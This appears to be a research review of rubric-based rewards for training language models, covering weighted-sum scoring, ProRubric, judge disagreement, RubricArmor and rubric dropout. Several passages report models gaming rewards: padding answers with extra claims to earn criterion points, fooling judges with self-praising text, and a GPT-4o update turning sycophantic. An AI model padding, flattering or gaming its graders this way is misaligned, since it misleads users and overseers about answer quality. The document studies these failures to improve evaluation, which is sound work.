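$$v_G = \prod_{i \in G} q_i, \qquad W_G = \sum_{i \in G} |w_i|, \qquad R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_G W_G\,v_G$$

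This is conjunctive grouping. If the criteria are independent, the value of improving on one of them becomes

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{grouped}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_G}{W} \prod_{j \in G,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

In a group of four, if the model meets each of the other three criteria half the time, their product is one eighth. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the product is about 0.73. Meeting a criterion therefore adds little to the score when most of the group is missing, but a lot when it is the only one missing.

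The five criteria for the sprained ankle fall naturally into two groups. Keeping weight off the ankle, naming a sign that calls for an X-ray and not recommending a run are worth 14 points together, and the ice and the bandage are worth 6. Suppose there is also a third answer, which has everything except the sign that calls for an X-ray:

| Formula | Base answer | Answer without the X-ray sign | Tuned answer |
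|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Conjunctive grouping | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Grouping ranks the base answer above the one that leaves out the X-ray sign, but it doesn't penalize the tuned answer's false claim, which breaks no criterion. The paper's full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group. A clause against false reassurance about a fracture would cut the tuned answer's score to 0.30, but someone would still have to think of including it.

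According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of the weighted sum: scoring criteria independently lets an answer earn credit that depends on a prerequisite it hasn't met. For instance, an answer could earn points for explaining how to get to an emergency department without saying that the user should go to one. Lv and colleagues map which criteria depend on which others and withhold credit when a prerequisite isn't met. ProRubric doesn't need this map, but it also can't tell a prerequisite from any other member of a group.

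### Edits made before any training

The compensation argument makes a prediction that needs no training run. If easy additions pay and serious omissions cost little, the reward should show it as soon as someone edits an answer. The researchers altered the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the average change in reward, on a scale of 100 points:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
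|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The first row supports the argument. Naming one more item adds 7.3 points under the weighted sum, and grouping the same criteria removes that gain. Under the weighted sum, an answer that gained an item but lost its key advice would score about 6 points higher.

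The fourth row fits less well. If a weighted sum hides a missed decision because points from other criteria make up for it, grouping should lower the score sharply when the key advice is dropped. Yet the score under grouping falls by only 0.8 points, less than rewording alone changes it. One possible reason is that the base model's answer already fails a group, in which case the formula can't lower that group's score any further. The judge may also have inferred the advice from the rest of the answer, which is one of the errors described above. Whatever the reason, none of the three rewards gives the model much incentive to keep the most important sentence in its answer.

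### Training with other formulas

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards on the same medical prompts. The main outcome is appropriateness, the score on the physicians' consensus criteria. It fell by more than half when the reward was the weighted sum. Each result for a tuned model is the average of three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
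|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same checklist, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. Two other changes, which kept the weighted sum, had almost no effect. One halved the length limit. The other tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting rules, and penalized needless tests. Shortening the answers was therefore not enough on its own, but the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at the original length.

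The fourth row is a hybrid in which the judge reads the whole checklist, as a rubric-based judge does, but gives one mark from 1 to 10, as a holistic judge does. It did as well as ProRubric, even though it uses no grouping, rewriting or failure clauses. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results with a judge of this kind. Groups also don't have to be scored all or nothing, since a version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per group reached 36.3. In the better rewards, the judge considers several criteria together before giving a score.

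The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the formula, because the judge's task changes along with it. In the grouped version, the judge returns one verdict for a whole group of criteria, instead of separate verdicts that a program then multiplies. The judge may therefore make different errors. A group of eight criteria is in effect one compound requirement, and judges often pass compound requirements that an answer meets only in part. A cleaner test would collect separate verdicts and multiply them afterwards.

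Judge error occurred in these runs. On 27.5% of the physicians' desirable criteria, a model related to the training judge passed the base model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. This share rose to 44–46% for the models tuned on the weighted sum.

### How much of the loss the formula explains

Changing the formula recovers only part of the loss. For the 4B model, grouping recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness and 38% of the loss in overall score. For the 8B model, the figures were 35% and 55%. In a second set of runs, the model trained with ProRubric still scored 50.3 after 50 steps, when most of the decline under the weighted sum had already happened. By step 300 its score had fallen to 35.3, so ProRubric slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

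The rubric-free judges still disagree about medicine. Among pairs with a clear winner, GPT-5.6-luna picks the base model over the ProRubric model 80% of the time and over the model tuned on the weighted sum 94% of the time. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the corresponding figures are 33% and 66%.

Part of the remaining loss may come from adding the groups' scores together. One training prompt is about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric condenses the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points, and the 59-point group covers recognising an emergency. An answer that fails this group and satisfies the rest still gets 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

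Extra material also continues to raise the score. When the researchers added correct, relevant but unrequested content to the base model's medical answers, the weighted sum rose by 22.7 points, three times the gain from naming an item. In a small comparison on 35 prompts, adding such content at the end of the answer raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and the ProRubric reward by 48.8. No criterion required this material, so either it happened to satisfy criteria that the original answer had missed, or the judge gave credit for a loose match. ProRubric's medical answers are more than three times as long as the base model's, as one would expect if the reward rises with added content.

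In the other domains, the effect of the formula depended on the rubric. In dialogue, ProRubric removed nearly all of the loss, and so did simple regrouping in the one run the paper reports for it. In science, regrouping, an overall score and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 of the roughly 11 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Science criteria ask for substantive steps, such as deriving a threshold energy, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edits, so regrouping had few easily earned points to remove. The improvement in writing also came from training on a weighted sum, so adding up criteria doesn't always make a model worse.

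A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its base, is another test of the view. With the weighted sum and a penalty strength of 0.01, appropriateness was still only 27.9. At 0.04 it recovered to 49.3, but the gain in coverage shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8, so the model had nearly stopped learning. ProRubric offered a better trade-off at 0.01, with appropriateness at 48.0 and a coverage gain of 3.9 points. At 0.04, however, its lead over the weighted sum was only 4.3 points, below the target of at least 5 that the researchers had set before the test.

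The most informative result adds a criterion. The researchers appended their broadly worded criterion on scope and fit to every checklist, with the average weight of a ProRubric group. Appropriateness rose under both ways of scoring the original checklist:

| Scoring of the checklist | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

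Under the weighted sum, the missing criterion was worth 8.2 points, almost as much as regrouping. The benefits of the new criterion and the overall score are nearly additive, which suggests that the gap in the rubric and the way its criteria are combined are largely separate problems. The researchers note that the added criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so this test was easier than one with an unrelated standard. Even with both changes, the model remained 10 points below its base.

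These results concern the damage that a reward does during training. A weighted sum can still work well for detecting that damage afterwards, since the appropriateness score is a weighted sum and it showed the whole fall. Few of its criteria apply to each conversation, so a failure on one of them isn't averaged with thirty other results. In a longer rubric, a different formula could give such a failure more influence, but only if some criterion detects it.

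## How far a rubric-free verdict can be trusted

The claim that training made the medical model worse depends on the judges that had no rubric, which are language models following instructions written by researchers. If those judges were wrong, there may have been no loss of quality for the rubric to miss. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues' study nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had doctors compare the tuned model's answers with the base model's.

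### What the judges were told

For each of the five qualities that Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges marked, the instructions described what the marks mean:

| Quality | Lowest mark (1) | Marks in between | Highest mark (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Misses nearly all key topics | 4: covers about half | Covers everything relevant |
| Factual correctness | Five or more false claims | 3: three or four; 5: one or two | No detectable errors |
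| Conciseness | Extreme padding or repetition | 4: some unnecessary content | No wasted sentences |
| Relevance | Much off-topic material | 4: some drift or padding | Entirely on the question |
| Safety | Dangerous advice or no critical warnings | 4: some gaps | Suitable caveats, nothing harmful |

Completeness is the only criterion that rewards an answer for covering more. Padding can lower two of the marks, including the one for relevance, because the description of a middling relevance mark also mentions padding.

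The judges could weigh the qualities as they saw fit when giving the overall mark, but the researchers told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The tuned model's answers differ from the base model's in much the same way. Taken literally, the instruction rarely applies, because the base model's average mark for factual correctness was 4.85, which corresponds to one or two false claims. The instruction may still have inclined the judges towards the shorter answer.

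An instruction that names the suspected fault can help a judge notice a real problem, but it can also lead the judge to find that fault where there is none. Repeating the comparison without the instruction would show how much of the preference for the base model depends on it.

The judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had to consider needless length, but only as the last of four points. This didn't make every judge reject longer answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the tuned model on science tasks, and both judges did so on writing tasks. That is somewhat reassuring about the milder instruction, but Mahmoud and colleagues used a more pointed one, and these results don't rule out that it biased verdicts against longer answers.

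### Judges that disagree about the same answers

In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model in 1.2% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3% of the pairs it decided. In dialogue, the figures were 24.3% and 44.9%. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

In science, the two judges chose opposite winners in at least 113 of the 300 pairs, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the tuned model in 262 and GPT-5.6-luna picked the base model in 151. The percentages alone can't show this, since they leave out undecided pairs and the judges could have decided different ones. Careless guessing is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, because a judge's choice counted only if it held in both orders. The judges also had the same instructions. They seem to differ in how much extra length they will accept for extra content.

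GPT-5.6-luna was more favourable to the base model than the other judge was in all four domains. The two judges still agreed on the winner where the models differed enough, preferring the base model in medicine and the tuned model in writing. In science, they picked different winners.

A win rate close to 0 or 100% can also hide a difference between two tuned models. When the researchers replaced the weighted sum with ProRubric in science, the base model's win rate fell from 90.3% to 59.7% with GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, but rose only from 1.2% to 1.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yet when DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared the two tuned models directly, with at most 2,048 tokens per answer, it preferred the ProRubric model in 79% of decided science pairs.

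Judges tend to agree more when they have criteria. With the physicians' consensus criteria, the same two judges ranked eleven versions of the medical model in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.84). In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, every judge used a fixed rubric, and scores on a scale from 0 to 1 differed by an average of 0.021 within a model family and 0.039 between families.

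In Mahmoud and colleagues' calibration test, each member of the reference panel agreed with the majority of the other two on at least 95% of the rubric criteria. This agreement helps anyone who needs repeatable scores, but it doesn't make the scores correct.

The same caution applies to the agreement among the three rubric-free judges in that study. All three preferred the base model on most medical prompts, but they had all received the same rule about long lists and short accurate answers, which may explain some of their agreement. The two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* add independent support, because they also preferred the base model in medicine, with different instructions and a different base model. Because all five judges agree, the evidence for medicine is much stronger than the evidence for science or dialogue.

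### Whether the longer answers are less factual

The lower marks for factual correctness, which looked like the most solid part of the judges' case, are weak evidence of a higher error rate because the instructions define those marks by the number of false claims, not their share of all claims. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, one of them false, and a long answer makes 30, three of them false. Both are wrong 10% of the time, but the short answer should get a 5 and the long one a 3.

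Mahmoud and colleagues provide a check on this. They extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 medical prompts at eight stages of training and counted how many were incorrect. They then correlated these counts with the rubric scores, measuring every value against the average for its own prompt:

| Rubric score | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Error rate per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based criteria | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
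| Absence-based criteria | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

When an answer met more presence-based criteria than usual for its prompt, it tended to make more claims and more incorrect ones, but a given claim was no more likely to be wrong. If $n$ is the number of claims and $e$ the error rate, the number of false claims is

$$F = n\,e$$

If the error rate $e$ stays the same, the number of false statements $F$ grows with the number of statements $n$. The high-scoring answers can therefore fairly be called "less factual" in the sense that they contain more false statements, but the correlations don't show that their statements are less reliable.

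Whether the number or the rate of false claims matters more depends on how someone uses the answer. A patient who follows all the advice in an answer is exposed to every false claim in it, so a longer answer with three false claims is worse than a shorter one with a single false claim. If both answers have the same error rate, a patient who looks up one fact runs the same risk with either, and is more likely to find the fact in the longer one.

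The correlations also don't rule out a modest change in the error rate during training, because they only measure how it moved with the rubric score. On HealthBench the correlation with the presence-based score was again about zero (−0.01), yet the researchers describe the error rate as "generally non-decreasing" during training. One group of presence-based criteria, which only require an answer to mention a topic, had a weak positive correlation with the error rate on the medical prompts (+0.09). This fits the idea that a model can satisfy such criteria without getting the details right.

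If the researchers had pooled all prompts and all stages of training, higher rubric scores would have appeared to go with the same number of false claims or fewer, because answers to hard questions tend to have both lower scores and more errors. An invented example with two prompts shows the effect:

| Prompt | Model | Rubric score | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Base | 0.6 | 1 |
| Easy | Tuned | 0.8 | 2 |
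| Hard | Base | 0.2 | 4 |
| Hard | Tuned | 0.4 | 5 |

On each prompt, the tuned model scores higher and makes one more false claim. But across all four rows, the correlation between score and false claims is −0.71, because the easy prompt has both the highest scores and the fewest false claims. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled figures could conclude that optimising for the rubric had made the answers more accurate.

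The claim counts partly support the judges, since the number of false claims did rise. But the mark for factual correctness also depends on length. At the same error rate, an answer that makes more claims will contain more false ones and lose marks under these instructions. The marks for conciseness, relevance and factual correctness may therefore all partly reflect the same increase in length.

### What agreement on single criteria can establish

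Both papers compared their judges with human experts, who checked separate criteria rather than choosing the better of two answers.

The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored about 80 on macro-F1 in a test that covered 100 prompts in each subject and used only criteria with a positive weight. Counting a criterion as failed only if all three judges rejected it gave about the same agreement with the experts. In medicine, asking about each criterion separately instead of all at once changed the results by less than 1.5 points. These figures are good evidence that the panel can apply a rubric, but little evidence that the same models would weigh an extra page of information against two extra errors as a doctor would.

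DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 overall, against 0.65 for the average physician, but it varied by theme. The model did better than the average physician on global health (0.69 against 0.65), matched physicians on emergency referrals (0.65), and did much worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 0.71 overall in HealthBench's own evaluation, so a newer judge does not necessarily agree more closely with physicians.

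The physicians' labels are also an imperfect standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of cases have exactly two graders. When the two disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, a majority vote cannot settle which of them was right.

### How often experts agree on a whole answer

Experts also disagree when they compare whole answers. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared models' work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, with ties counting as half, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

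For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed in 71.4% of cases. They agreed more often on law and regulation than on the arts or daily life.

Medical answers are no easier to judge. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose the better answer in each of 7,034 pairs. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. They split two to one on the rest, so any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time.

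If experts agree on only about 70% of pairs, a language model that often departs from one expert's choice is not necessarily a poor judge. A verdict on a single pair deserves little confidence, but a comparison of two models uses hundreds of pairs, and random errors affect such a total in a predictable way. Suppose doctors would prefer the base model on a share $s$ of the prompts, and a judge reaches the doctors' verdict with probability $a$, whichever model they prefer. Leaving out ties, the judge prefers the base model on a share

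$$o = a\,s + (1-a)(1-s)$$

If doctors preferred the base on 40% of prompts and $a$ were 0.7, the judge would prefer it on 46%. Random errors pull the result towards 50%, but as long as the judge is right more often than wrong, they can't on average turn a minority into a majority.

Chance errors alone therefore do not explain the reversal in medicine well. If doctors actually prefer the tuned model, the judges would need a shared bias against its answers. The judges' verdicts give some reason to consider this. An unbiased judge that matches doctors 70% of the time ($a = 0.7$) could prefer the base model on at most 70% of prompts, even if doctors preferred it every time, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro preferred it on 73.0% and 72.4%. Either these judges matched doctors more than 70% of the time, or their errors favoured the base model. Higher agreement is quite possible, because a short answer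 and one nearly three times as long may be easier to tell apart than the pairs in other studies. In *GDPval*, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from that of professionals.

Patwardhan and colleagues found a similar bias in their automated grader, which was based on GPT-5. It agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's own capable models, and they connect this to models' tendency to favour their own output. That tendency probably doesn't explain the medical result, because Mahmoud and colleagues' judges came from three developers and both sets of answers came from versions of a Qwen model. A shared dislike of long answers is a more plausible explanation.

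Even a correct preference doesn't show how bad the losing response is. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". The experts rated the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of cases, and catastrophic in roughly 3%. In 23%, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

### Experts' preferences compared with rubric scores

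The most direct comparison of the two methods using human experts as judges comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to evaluate documents for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an email to a client or analysing a deposition. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgement and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored the documents with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better document in each pair. The intended levels of quality gave the researchers a standard that didn't depend on either method.

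| Result | Rubric scores | Overall preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality document came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The first row counts a tie in rubric scores as half a win, so chance would produce 50%. By that measure, the lawyers' rubric scores barely distinguished the levels. One reason is that when two documents from different levels were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three quarters of the time. Removing the rubric's penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results.

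This supports overall judgement, but the better documents also tended to be longer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the lower-quality documents, reversing which document in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applies to the whole result, removing it would lower the figure for preferences to about 56%, close to the 54% for rubrics. The comparison is rough, because the rubric scores may have depended on length too. The researchers don't call the whole effect a bias, because length can be part of quality in legal work, where covering exceptions and alternative readings takes space.

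All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested also distinguished the levels better by comparing documents than by applying the rubrics. GPT-5.4, which was also on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, agreed only modestly with the lawyers. Its ranking of the three levels had an average correlation with theirs of 0.375 for preferences and 0.200 for rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini agreed more closely on both, at 0.611 and 0.242. A ranking of only three levels is a coarse measure, but these figures are no reason to assume that a more capable model's overall preference is closer to an expert's.

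The poor results for rubrics in law may also be partly due to the particular rubrics used. In the study of research reports, the researchers trained a model to write rubrics that reproduce experts' preferences. On new pairs, these rubrics picked the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, not far below the 71.4% agreement among the experts. Criteria fitted to overall preferences can therefore come fairly close to them. The RubricHub criteria in the medical experiments were not fitted to doctors' preferences, so there is less reason to expect them to track those preferences.

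The legal study makes it harder to predict how doctors would judge the tuned medical model. The lawyers' preferences partly tracked greater length, while the language models that judged the medical answers preferred shorter ones. If doctors also favoured longer answers, they might prefer the tuned model's answers despite the additional false claims. An evaluator would still need to know whether the doctors had noticed those claims to interpret that preference.

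## Which evaluation designs expose failures that no criterion names

A judge without a rubric can notice a fault that nobody has listed, but its verdict may reflect its instructions or a preference for answers of a certain length. Developers and researchers have also tried to find such faults by changing who looks at the answers, changing the rubric, or adjusting or replacing the score.

### Letting people use the model

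In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company released it anyway and withdrew it a few days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training combined several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

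| Evaluation | What it covered | Result before release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Free conversation with the model | Some found its behaviour slightly off, or worried about its tone and style |
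| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | None |

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The users in the A/B test had no rubric either, and they saw whole answers. Their approval shows that overall judgement can miss a loss of quality when the fault is pleasant. The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, and this knowledge probably helped them more than having no criteria did.

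OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it, but the company had no test for it. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, but named none, and to block releases because of qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. In its earlier post on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised more ways for users to test models before release.

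We can't tell from this case how often such warnings are right, because OpenAI does not report how many earlier updates also felt slightly off to someone and then caused no trouble. The testers also didn't say what was wrong or how often it happened, so their impression was easy to overrule with figures. Free conversation also depends on what the tester knows. Someone without medical training could miss the error if a model said that being able to move your toes rules out a fracture.

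### One general criterion in every rubric

A cheaper approach is to add a criterion to the rubric that approximates the testers' overall impression. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with a criterion on scope and fit, which raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum.

They gave the criterion a lot of weight. If a checklist has a total weight of $W$ and ProRubric divides it into $K$ groups, the new criterion gets $W/K$. Its share of the enlarged total is

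$$\frac{W/K}{W + W/K} = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

With two to five groups, the general criterion makes up between a third and a sixth of the score. In a checklist of 30 criteria, it counts as much as 6 to 15 average ones.

The gain was consistent across all three training runs, which ended between 33.7 and 34.5. Coverage rose slightly, from 32.1 to 33.7. Scores from GPT-5.6-luna, a harsher grader, also rose, from 14.4 to 18.0. The average answer shrank only from 11,700 to 10,600 characters.

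The edits made before training show that the criterion can penalise a fault that no other criterion names. With the criterion, recommending a needless, risky test lowered the weighted sum by 4.6 points, whereas without it the sum barely changed. The gain from naming one more item also fell from 7.3 points to 3.0. However, dropping the key advice still lowered the sum by only half a point.

False alarms are the main drawback. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the training judge's "unmet" verdicts on the base model's original answers, it considered 52.0% of them unwarranted. In total, 54.0% of the answers failed. If the sample was typical, about 26% of all answers failed rightly and 28% wrongly.

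Answers with added rubric terms failed far more often than they did before the edit. If the rate of unwarranted verdicts reported earlier for answers with added detail also applies here, the judge rightly failed about 27% of them, almost the same as before the edit. Nearly all of the increase would then be false alarms. This estimate is rough because the sample may have mixed several kinds of edit and the reviewing model can also be wrong.

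Such a criterion can still be useful in training, where a false alarm that affects every answer in a group cancels out. It is less reliable for comparing a tuned model with its base, because the tuned model's longer answers would trigger more false alarms and exaggerate the loss of quality.

### Criteria revised as the model changes

A rubric written before training can't include habits that the model picks up later. Mahmoud and colleagues cite two projects that address this by updating the criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) derives new criteria by comparing pairs of answers, and *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses evolving rubrics to train models for research tasks.

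Comparing two answers can reveal a flaw that no criterion names. If one of two answers about a sprained ankle contains a false claim about toes, a judge who notices it can write a criterion against it, and later answers that repeat the claim will lose points. The method works only if the judge notices the flaw and the answers don't share it. Once the model pads every answer in the same way, comparing two of its current answers will not reveal the padding. An answer from the base model would be a better comparison.

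*Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang and colleagues, draws its criteria from differences between very good answers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The method's rubrics picked the better answer 74.0% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the prompt. But two very good answers are unlikely to contain the mistakes of a small model that has begun to pad its replies.

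Developers can also write criteria against tricks they have already seen. Mahmoud and colleagues report that in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), models fooled the judge with artefacts and wordy evaluations of their own answers, much like the self-praise in *OPD Before RL*. He, Li and colleagues responded with criteria that penalise such text. *Rubric Dropout* points out that someone has to write these criteria, and that they cover failures that are already known.

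### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang and colleagues look for the gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, has a language model attack the rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but still fails the task. If the judge gives the answer full marks, a separate quality judge checks that the fault is real and serious. Another model then repairs the rubric. With $s$ as the rubric score, $R$ as the old rubric and $R'$ as the revised one, an attack with answer $y$ succeeds if

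$$s(y; R) = 1 \quad \text{and the quality judge confirms the fault}$$

and the repair stands if

$$s(y; R') < 1 \quad \text{and a reviewer approves the new criteria}$$

The reviewer, also a language model, checks that the new criteria detect the fault and that the valid old ones remain. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted repair.

In one of the paper's examples, the answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

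On the nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than the rubrics from *Chasing the Tail*. On one benchmark, the repairs raised the average number of criteria per rubric only from 4.36 to 4.66, so they mostly sharpened existing criteria.

The attacker has to write an actual answer. When it only described possible faults, accuracy fell to 71.7%, and on a set of difficult chat prompts it was lower than with the unrepaired rubrics. Yang and colleagues suspect that repairs for unconfirmed faults penalise good answers. When the attacker wrote answers that met the criteria but had no deliberate fault, accuracy was 72.8%.

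RubricArmor addresses failures that no criterion names, but only those the attacker thinks of. Seven rounds can expose only a few of the false claims that an answer might contain. The quality judge also has to recognise that a claim is false, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

Requiring full marks is another limitation, because the tuned medical model beat its base under the rubric without coming near full marks. A search closer to that case would look for answers that score higher than the base model's but are worse. Yang and colleagues did not run such a search, and their tests on answer pairs don't show whether a repaired rubric would have detected the loss.

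### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the criteria as they are but removes a random selection of them from the reward at each training step. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same selection, so their scores remain comparable. The design is meant to keep an easy trick, such as opening every answer with a neat summary, from being rewarded at every step.

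The mathematics shows what dropout changes. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the difference between answer $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. Before standardisation, the answer's advantage is $u_i = \sum_k m_k w_k \delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i}, \qquad \text{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

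If one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria, both have an expected advantage of 5 at a dropout rate of 50%. The standard deviation is 5 for the first answer and about 1.6 for the second, so exploiting a single criterion gives a much noisier training signal. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

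They added dropout to the RubricHub experiment described earlier and ran it with Qwen3 models of three sizes. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores on the outside rubrics late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

| Model size | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout / 30% / 50% | ResearchQA: no dropout / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
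| 4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed a model's best score. It mainly reduced the decline afterwards, and only partly. On ResearchQA, the 8B model lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 without it. Almost every setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken criterion dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes all three half the time, and this raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

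Dropout can't correct a rubric's overall bias or supply a missing criterion, as one of the paper's examples shows. The prompt asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Two of the 16 criteria call for a brief answer that stays on the age range. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice. Every random selection of these criteria still mostly rewards additions, and none includes a general criterion against false claims. The formula for the expected advantage supports the same conclusion, since on average dropout only rescales the incentives already in the rubric.

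The second judge is the useful part of the experiment for detecting a loss of quality. GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers on the outside rubrics, and without dropout the gap between the two judges' scores on HealthBench-Hard grew from 29 to 44 points. An evaluator who saw the gap widen while the stronger judge's score fell would have reason to stop training. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, but it only has to grade occasional samples. However, both judges grade only what the rubric covers.

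### Putting a price on length

Padding is the only common side effect that an evaluator can measure without a judge. HealthBench Professional and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card (2026) both penalise longer answers, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. HealthBench Professional subtracts 2.94 points for every thousand characters beyond 2,000.

For any two models with average answers longer than that, there is a break-even price at which a gain in score no longer makes up for the extra length:

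$$c^{*} = \frac{s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{base}}}{\ell_{\text{tuned}} - \ell_{\text{base}}}$$

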